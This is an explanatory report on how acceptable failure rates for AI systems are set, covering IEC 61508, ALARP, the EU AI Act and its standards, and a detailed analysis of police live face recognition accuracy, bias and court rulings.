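The scales roughly agree because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A function that runs continuously and has one dangerous failure in 100 million hours fails about once in 10,000 years. So does a function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 in 10,000 demands.

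Using the wrong scale can make a system look far safer than it is. If the airline's refund agent skips the identity check once in 10,000 calls, it seems to be on the border between levels 3 and 4. But at 1,000 calls a day, it skips the check once every ten days (240 hours), which is about 400 times the rate allowed even at level 1.

To find the level a function needs, engineers start from the risk without it. Imagine a paper mill where, about once a year, a worker climbs into a baling press to clear a jam while the power is on. If nothing stopped the press, one entry in ten would be fatal, so the mill would expect a death every ten years. At present an attendant watches the press and hits the stop button. The mill wants to replace the attendant with a camera and an AI model that recognises people. If it will accept no more than one death in 5,000 years, then

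**highest acceptable failure rate = (1 death in 5,000 years) ÷ (1 death in 10 years) = 1 in 500**

This falls within level 2. IEC 61508 supplies the levels and the method, but the mill or a regulator has to set the figure of one death in 5,000 years.

The level also determines how strictly engineers must design and check the software. The standard was written with conventional programs in mind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, includes a series on functional safety for AI that ISO and IEC were still preparing in July 2026.

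### As low as reasonably practicable

UK law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in Edwards v National Coal Board, a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

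The UK's Health and Safety Executive generally considers a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year intolerable for workers and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Even the attendant would keep the risk at the press between those limits. If he misses 1 entry in 50 and four workers share the risk, each faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of death a year.

Suppose one camera fails on 1 entry in 500. Adding a second camera at another angle would lower this to 1 in 2,000 and cost £500 a year. It would prevent 0.00015 deaths a year, which is worth £300 if the mill values preventing a death at £2 million. The cost is less than twice the benefit, which is not a gross disproportion, so the mill should add the second camera and set its threshold at 1 in 2,000. If the second camera cost £20,000 a year, 67 times the benefit, the mill could accept 1 in 500.

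An ALARP threshold therefore changes with prices and technology. The employer first decides what meets it, but an inspector or a court can overrule that decision, sometimes only after an accident.

### Comparison with the people replaced

The mill could instead ask only that the camera does better than the attendant. The three methods then give three thresholds, and the number of staged entries that the camera must pass without a miss, from the zero-failure bound, differs as much:

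| Method | Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | The answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the attendant | 1 in 50 | 149 | Which person the mill chooses |
| Fixed limit | 1 in 500 | 1,497 | How many deaths are tolerable |
| ALARP | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | The price of a second camera |

A camera that misses 1 entry in 60 would miss entries at more than eight times the rate the fixed limit allows. But if the mill rejects it and keeps the attendant, its workers face a slightly higher risk than they would with the camera. This is the best argument for comparing a system with what it replaces. The drawback is that a poor baseline produces a poor threshold. The mill might do much better than either the camera or the attendant by fitting a gate that cuts the power.

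When a system is judged against a person, the standard also depends on which person is chosen. If a rested attendant misses 1 entry in 200 and a tired one misses 1 in 20, a system compared with tired attendants at a mill with long shifts has an easier target to beat. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this problem by requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver.

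A comparison is also valid only for the conditions it covers, as the difference between city streets and freeways showed for Waymo. An average can hide a change in who gets hurt, for example if the camera misses workers in dark clothing more often than the attendant did. Some systems also do work that no person did before. No caseworker ever scored all 10,000 of the city's benefit claims, so the city has no human error rate to compare the system with.

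### What Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. They must also reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

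Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A hospital can therefore compare two sepsis systems before buying one, but the law does not set a minimum accuracy that both must reach.

Neither article contains a number. Article 9 does not specify who judges the residual risk, but the provider runs the process and so judges first. For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance with the Act, without an outside assessor. A market surveillance authority can dispute the result later.

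Defining a threshold in advance still leaves open how strict it should be. The city's fraud system wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants overall, so it would pass if the provider had set the limit at 5% and fail if the provider had set it at 3%. The 5% limit would also let through a system that wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants born abroad, unless the provider had set a separate limit for each group.

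Requiring providers to define thresholds in advance is still useful, because a provider that chose its limit after seeing the 4% result could always choose one the system meets. But developers test their models constantly while building them, so an authority would need dated records to know whether the threshold came first.

Article 9 is close to ALARP but does not adopt it. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a requirement that does not mention cost. Applied literally to the mill, this would require the second camera even at £20,000 a year. But the article also calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, which a provider could cite to justify not buying the camera.

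### The postponement of 2026

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as the city's fraud system, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The second group probably includes the sepsis system, as a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that are to enforce the rules.

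The regulation also changed which law will apply. If a product's own safety law protects people at least as well as a requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the Commission can limit that requirement for the product. For machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, and these would cover the mill's camera. In general, if a model of an AI system is on sale before the new dates, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the rules until its design changes significantly.

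Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

### Standards without risk levels

The JRC, the Commission's research centre, says that technical standards define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. The Commission requests and reviews a harmonised standard, then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

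The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard existed, EN 18286 on quality management. That status took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

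EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, with requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A provider could have excellent procedures for approving reliability thresholds and still choose a lax one.

EN 18228, on risk management, is the standard most directly relevant to acceptable risk, but it is unfinished. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards institute, gave the German public until 11 November 2026 to comment on the draft. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date.

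The finished standard may not settle the question either. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has an annex on setting such criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where doing so is hardest.

Providers must also take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. This amounts to comparing a system with other products instead of with people. It could raise the threshold as technology improves, but it offers little protection if the whole industry performs badly. Epic's old sepsis model could have passed for accepted practice when hundreds of hospitals were using it.

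A separate standard on accuracy is also planned. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as covering concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A standard that broad could explain how to measure a catch rate, but it could hardly set the right minimum rate for sepsis.

### An audit based on functional trustworthiness

One attempt to fill the gap begins with statistics. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, objected that the draft AI Act required a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. The final text has no such level either. They proposed that every assessment should rest on three elements, which the mill can illustrate:

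1. *A precise definition of the application domain.* The mill describes the camera, the lighting on each shift, the workers' clothing and the ways into the press, in enough detail that an independent engineer could draw random cases from the description.
2. *Minimum performance requirements that come from the risks.* Here the requirement is at most 1 missed entry in 500.
3. *A test on independent random samples.* The mill stages 1,497 randomly chosen entries, with the press switched off, and the camera must recognise the person every time.

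The second element reverses the usual order of a risk assessment. Nessler and colleagues treat the likelihood of a failure as a target that the developers have to meet, rather than as something to estimate.

They insist on drawing the test cases after training, because the result is invalid if the developers learn anything about the cases. For the same reason, they reject fixed test sets for certification. If a certifier used the same 1,497 recordings for every camera, suppliers would eventually train on them. They also call it a fallacy that representative training data guarantees fairness, since only testing the finished model can show how it treats each group.

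TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company that employs Doms, offers certificates based on an audit catalogue that uses this concept. It therefore has a commercial interest in mandatory testing, although the statistical argument doesn't depend on that interest.

The method works best for a system that does one well-defined job and doesn't change after testing. Nessler and colleagues think testers can measure a chatbot's answers to typical first questions, but can hardly predict what a determined user will get it to produce.

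The audit also requires a minimum reliability figure, which it cannot determine. The requirement of 1 in 500 follows from the mill's decision to accept one death in 5,000 years. If the mill accepted one in 500 years, the camera would only need to be as reliable as the attendant. Nessler and colleagues call setting the minimum "a most delicate task" because it involves ethical considerations, and they do not propose who should do it.

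### Should providers or the public decide?

The case for leaving the decision to providers is partly practical. High-risk AI includes fraud scores, sepsis alerts and exam marking, and no single failure rate could suit them all. A number in a statute may be out of date before it takes effect, and changing it takes years. EU product laws also already divide the work this way. According to the European Commission's reply to an official inquiry, they have contained only "essential requirements" since 1985 and have left technical details to standards.

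That inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. It had earlier requested some of these documents, and Commission officials replied that they had none showing whom the experts worked for.

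The European Commission defends the process as "private, independently operating", driven by the market and based on consensus. Its officials attend the committee's meetings, must check that a finished standard matches the law, and can refuse to list it. They cannot otherwise interfere with its technical content. If the law requires only "acceptable" risk, it is hard to argue that a standard conflicts with the law because it lets providers decide what level is acceptable.

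The committees also include groups from outside industry. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the rush to finish may reduce these groups' influence. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it passes its public enquiry. Any comments are then left for the next version. If the risk management standard skips the vote, its first edition will not change in response to objections about the missing risk levels.

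The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since sided with the critics on openness. In a request announced on 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing minutes would let outsiders see who argued for what, but it would not move the decision to an elected body.

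The disagreement is largely about whether acceptable risk is a technical detail. Part of the mill's calculation is technical, and the mill and its supplier know better than any legislator how often workers enter the press and how many entries would be fatal. But the calculation also requires someone to decide how many deaths are tolerable. That is a judgement about other people's lives, and the provider that makes it also profits from a lower reliability requirement. A public body could set that figure and leave the engineers to derive the failure rate. Aviation regulators already do something similar when they require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

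This division is harder to apply to rights. A parliament would have to vote on how many honest claimants may lose their rent money by mistake, and its members may prefer not to set that number. If they don't, the city's provider sets it, and claimants may never learn what it is.

A public limit gives a provider that already meets it no reason to do better. The UK's approach to workplace risk therefore combines two of the methods. The regulator publishes a level of risk that it considers intolerable, and employers must still reduce the risk below that level as far as is reasonably practicable. Under this approach, the mill would have to buy the £500 camera even if its first camera already met the limit.

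## What does the procedure look like for live face recognition by police?

Police use live face recognition to scan the face of everyone who passes a camera and look for people on a list. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than three million faces in a year and counted ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Assessors can choose tests for it by the same steps as for the sepsis alerts. They can measure how often the system is wrong, but two of its main hazards would remain even if it made no errors.

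### From the camera to the officer's decision

A camera on a van or lamp post films people as they walk through a space called the zone of recognition. Software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It then compares the template with templates made from the watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Each comparison produces a score for how similar the two faces are. If the best score reaches the match threshold, officers receive an alert. They compare the pictures themselves and decide whether to stop the person.

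In 2022 the Met and South Wales Police both used NEC's NeoFace software, which had a default threshold of 0.60. Mansfield tested it for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). Besides the threshold, the software has settings that determine which faces it compares. When Mansfield relaxed these settings, the system recognised more people on the watchlist, but some of the extra faces were poor images that were more likely to match the wrong person.

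### What the system is for and whom it affects

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes the system as helping officers locate people on a watchlist in real time. The system can fail by raising an alert for the wrong person (a false alert) or by missing a listed person who walks past. Officers can also fail by treating an alert as proof of identity.

The operating envelope includes the software version, the threshold, the cameras, the lighting, the crowd density, and the size and quality of the watchlist. A watchlist of 10,000 photographs gives each passer-by about ten times as many chances of a false match as a list of 1,000, so a false alert rate is incomplete without the watchlist size.

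The system affects everyone who passes the cameras, whether or not they are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also includes people on the watchlist who are elsewhere, because a false alert can record them as present. An assessment should also consider people who stay away because of the cameras.

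### Matching the hazards to tests

| Hazard | Test | Can testing settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stop or arrest | Count false alerts for people who are not on the list; stage false alerts and observe the officers | Yes, how often it happens |
| Missed suspect | Put volunteers on the list and count how often the system recognises them | Yes, how often it happens |
| Unequal error rates | Compare both errors between groups at the threshold the police use | Yes, how large the difference is |
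| Mass collection of biometric data | Check that the system deletes the data of people who match nobody | No, only whether the police keep the data |
| Deterred protest | None on the system itself; surveys could estimate how many people stay away | No |

A high false alert rate makes the system dangerous because a false alert can harm someone the police would otherwise have left alone. A low detection rate makes it less useful, but a missed suspect usually leaves the public no worse off than if there were no cameras, unless the force has cut its patrols because it trusts the cameras.

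The last two hazards arise when the system works as specified. During a trial in Western Australia, police pixelated the faces of people not on the watchlist and deleted them immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). An auditor could confirm the deletion, but the system would still have scanned everyone's face, whether or not police suspected them of anything.

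### How a reliable system can give mostly false alerts

Suppose that 50,000 people pass the cameras, that the system falsely flags 0.017% of unlisted people, and that it detects 89% of listed ones. The crowd is imaginary, but both rates come from Mansfield's study. The result depends heavily on how many listed people are in the crowd:

| | 20 listed people | 2 listed people |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 8.5 | 8.5 |
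| True alerts | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 32% | 83% |

The system is equally reliable in both cases, but the base rate, the share of people in the crowd who are on the list, differs. With fewer than about ten listed people among the 50,000, most alerts are false. An officer who learned to trust the alerts in a place where many wanted people pass could therefore be wrong about most alerts in a place where few wanted people pass.

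The base rate also makes it hard to judge a limit on false alerts. According to the National Physical Laboratory, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. A system at that limit would produce 50 false alerts in the same crowd. Even with 20 listed people present, about 74% of its alerts would be false.

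### How Mansfield tested the system

Mansfield's team recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with police cadets aged 12 to 18. The participants walked past the cameras about ten times each during five real police operations in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. The team kept them off the police watchlist to avoid disrupting the operations. Afterwards it replayed the video against a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, once with the participants' photographs on the list and once without.

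When the participants were on the list, the system recognised them on 89% of roughly 4,000 walks, and when they were not on it, the system raised 12 false alerts, a rate of 0.30%. Police watchlists are much smaller than the test list, so Mansfield divided this rate by 17.8 to estimate, rather than measure, the rate for a list of 10,000 photographs. The result is 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000.

Only seven people triggered the 12 false alerts, so repeated walks by the same person are not independent tests. The same is true of repeated runs of one airline task.

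At a threshold of 0.64, the system raised no false alerts. The zero-failure bound for 4,000 independent walks is 0.075%, or about 0.004% when scaled to a list of 10,000. But if each of the 405 participants counts as a single test, the scaled bound is ten times higher, about 0.04% (1 in 2,400).

Conditions in the street strongly affected how often the system recognised people. The detection rate was 91% when fewer than 71 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the most crowded day, the system recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of walks and taller people on 91%, probably because others hid the shorter people from the camera. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in the heat, and the replacement recognised significantly fewer people until Mansfield's team changed the software settings and replayed the video. The 94% he reports for Cardiff depends on that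 later correction.

The real detection rate is probably below 89%, because the team asked participants not to look down at their phones and photographed them within a day or two of their walks. In practice, a custody photograph may be years old. No officers reviewed the alerts, so the study measured the software and not the whole system.

### What the match threshold changes

A higher threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more listed people. The next table applies Mansfield's results to the crowd of 50,000 with 20 listed people and a watchlist of 10,000. The detection rate at 0.60 is 85% here because these results use the stricter face settings. The last column counts the participants the system falsely matched in the actual test against all 178,000 photographs.

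| Threshold | Detection rate | True alerts | False alerts | People falsely matched in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 15.8 | Fewer than 2 | None |
| 0.62 | 82% | 16.4 | Fewer than 2 | 1 Black |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17.0 | 7 | 4 Black, 2 Asian |
| 0.58 | 88% | 17.6 | 13.5 | 11 Black, 4 Asian |
| 0.56 | 94% | 18.8 | 32.5 | 22 Black, 8 Asian, 3 White |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 finds about two more listed people and adds about 25 false alerts. Most of the extra false alerts would be for Black participants, who made 29% of the walks but were two-thirds of the people the system falsely matched at 0.56.

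Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. He later told MPs he believed the police did not use the low thresholds at which the bias appeared (Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2023) was not reassured that police could reduce the bias by choosing the right settings, and pointed to repeated findings of institutional racism.

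### Are the errors equal at the recommended threshold?

Mansfield considered the system equitable at 0.60 because the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence that the groups faced the same risk, because so few people had a false alert. With the relaxed face settings, none of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was White. About 45% of participants were White, so if every group had faced the same risk, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%. Choosing this comparison after seeing the results makes it look stronger than it is, but the results still don't show that the groups faced the same risk.

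The 2026 evaluation used the same video to test Apollo 4, a live system from the company Corsight. With a list of 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 50 on Corsight's own scale, the overall false alert rate was 1 in 1,900, which meets the College of Policing's suggested limit. For Black women the rate was about 1 in 375, so the National Physical Laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting. It judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, but only three people had false alerts at that threshold, two Black and one Asian.

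At the settings used for the main results, NeoFace recognised Black women least often (83%), while Corsight's system recognised White men least often (86%) and Black men most often (94%). The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant for either product.

### The search of the national police database

UK police also use retrospective face recognition, in which they compare a photograph from an investigation with stored custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm, made by Cognitec, that searches the Police National Database. Testers used photographs of 401 participants from Mansfield's study and about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database, the correct person came first 3,510 times.

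That nearly perfect result says little about searches for people who are not in the database, since the algorithm will still return the closest faces it can find. A threshold can suppress those false matches, but the errors differ greatly between groups:

| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
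| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the algorithm failed to find 13% of Black participants, 9% of White participants and 2% of Asian participants. Misses mainly affect victims, whose cases may go unsolved, while a false match can make an innocent person in the database a suspect.

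A test result protects people only if someone acts on it. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The data protection regulator learned of it more than a year later and called the delay disappointing (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a measure against the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects.

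The government said in its defence that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every potential match. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) also reports that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases. The inspection did not cover live face recognition, but live systems depend on a similar human check. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in the US city made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as enough grounds for arrest.

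### What happened when police used live systems

| Use | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | More than 470,000 | 173 | Not stated |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 9 |
| London rail trial, reported in September 2026 | More than 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

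The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports the London arrests, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the Croydon figures. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000.

At Mansfield's false alert rate of 0.017%, three million faces would produce about 500 false alerts, but London had ten. A stricter threshold could explain most of the difference, since Mansfield saw no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. Only a test with volunteers on the list can measure the detection rate, because in deployments nobody knows how many listed people walked past without an alert.

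Police and their critics can describe the same errors with very different percentages. Western Australia's police divided nine false alerts by the number of faces scanned and reported an error rate of 0.00065%, a calculation Civil Liberties Australia disputes. The system's alerts led to 122 arrests, 146 contacts with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were false. This percentage measures how far an officer can trust an alert, whereas the police figure measures the risk to a passer-by. In London, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records reported by South West Londoner.

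Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged were Black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras had been Black, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black was about 1.2%. The cause may be the algorithm or a watchlist with many photographs of Black people, since false matches are usually between people of the same group. In either case, Black passers-by would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

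Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged and spoke briefly to the other six (Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*). Human review therefore prevented 40% of the mistaken stops and all the possible arrests. Ten cases are too few to establish that review will always prevent arrests. If the cases were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of false alerts lead to an arrest.

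In an earlier case, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist (CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. A higher threshold may not prevent such errors between relatives, so the officer's check may be the only safeguard for close lookalikes. In Mansfield's study, a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two photographs of the same person.

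### What the courts required of the police

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after it used live face recognition near him on a shopping street and at a protest in Cardiff. In R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully in three respects. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. In its data protection impact assessment, the force wrongly assumed that the system did not interfere with the right to private life, so it did not properly assess the risks to that right. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

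Public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality. The force failed to meet this duty because it relied on the supplier's assurances and didn't know whether the software was biased, partly because the manufacturer kept details of the training data secret. The court did not find that the software was biased. Mansfield's team collected its data two years after the judgment.

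The court rejected Bridges's argument that the use was disproportionate. It considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned. Human rights assessors normally treat a harm as more severe if it affects more people, so an impact assessment could reach a different conclusion.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major case, against the Met's policy of September 2024. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled for the police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Local Government Lawyer reports that they found the policy did not give officers unlawfully broad discretion and complied with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. The case was about whether the rules were clear enough, and Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial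 recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

### European limits and the planned British law

The EU's AI Act, which does not bind British police, has since February 2025 banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find a suspect in a serious crime listed in the Act. National law must also permit the use.

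Before using live face recognition, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. The restriction to three permitted purposes would probably rule out some British uses. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Checking whether people comply with such conditions is not one of the three purposes.

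The British government announced its own plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. Police could use face recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present. That rule would limit how many people they scan, and could reduce the share of alerts that are false by raising the proportion of scanned people who are wanted. The rules are to come through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

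### The police case and the civil liberties case

Police defend live facial recognition by citing the arrests made with it. The Met had made more than 2,100 by April 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if the law stops it from keeping pace with criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Supporters add that false alerts are rare and that an officer always makes the final decision.

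The Met also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the pilot compared with a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These figures are weaker evidence than the arrests because crime may also have fallen in similar areas without cameras. The arrests may still overstate the benefit, since police might have found some of the same people by other means.

Opponents object to the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch (2025) calls live face recognition a mass surveillance tool and points out that most of the people the technology flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. People may stay away from a protest if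 they expect an accurate system to identify them there.

### Which disagreements could better tests resolve?

Better tests could largely settle the dispute over unequal false alerts. Mansfield's study included 111 Black participants, and none had a false alert at a threshold of 0.64. If each person counts as one test, this shows only that their false alert rate with a watchlist of 10,000 is below about 1 in 670. With 167 Black participants and no false alerts, testers could show that the rate meets the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. Showing the same for Black women separately would take 167 Black women, again with no false alerts. The 1 in 670 rate and the sample size of 167 both rely on Mansfield's method of scaling down from a watchlist of 178,000.

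Police could also test the officers by staging false alerts with volunteers during ordinary shifts and recording how many people the officers stop, for how long, and whether they accept identity documents. This would show whether human review protects people as well as police believe, and whether officers treat Black and White volunteers alike.

To measure the effect on crime, forces could choose at random which of several similar areas get cameras first and compare the results. They could also check how many of the people they arrest had already avoided ordinary attempts to find them. A well-designed trial might show that the cameras prevent serious violence, or that spending the same money on detectives would achieve more.

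Researchers could estimate deterrence by asking people whether they would attend a protest with cameras, or by comparing attendance at similar events with and without cameras. The estimates would be uncertain because people may not do what they say they would. Even with a precise estimate, a legislator would still have to judge how many people may reasonably be deterred from a lawful protest in exchange for a given number of arrests.

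Testing cannot resolve the objection to scanning people without suspicion. With perfect software, the police in the earlier example would find all 20 listed people and stop nobody by mistake, but they would still have scanned 49,980 others. Parliament and the courts have to decide whether the police may do that.
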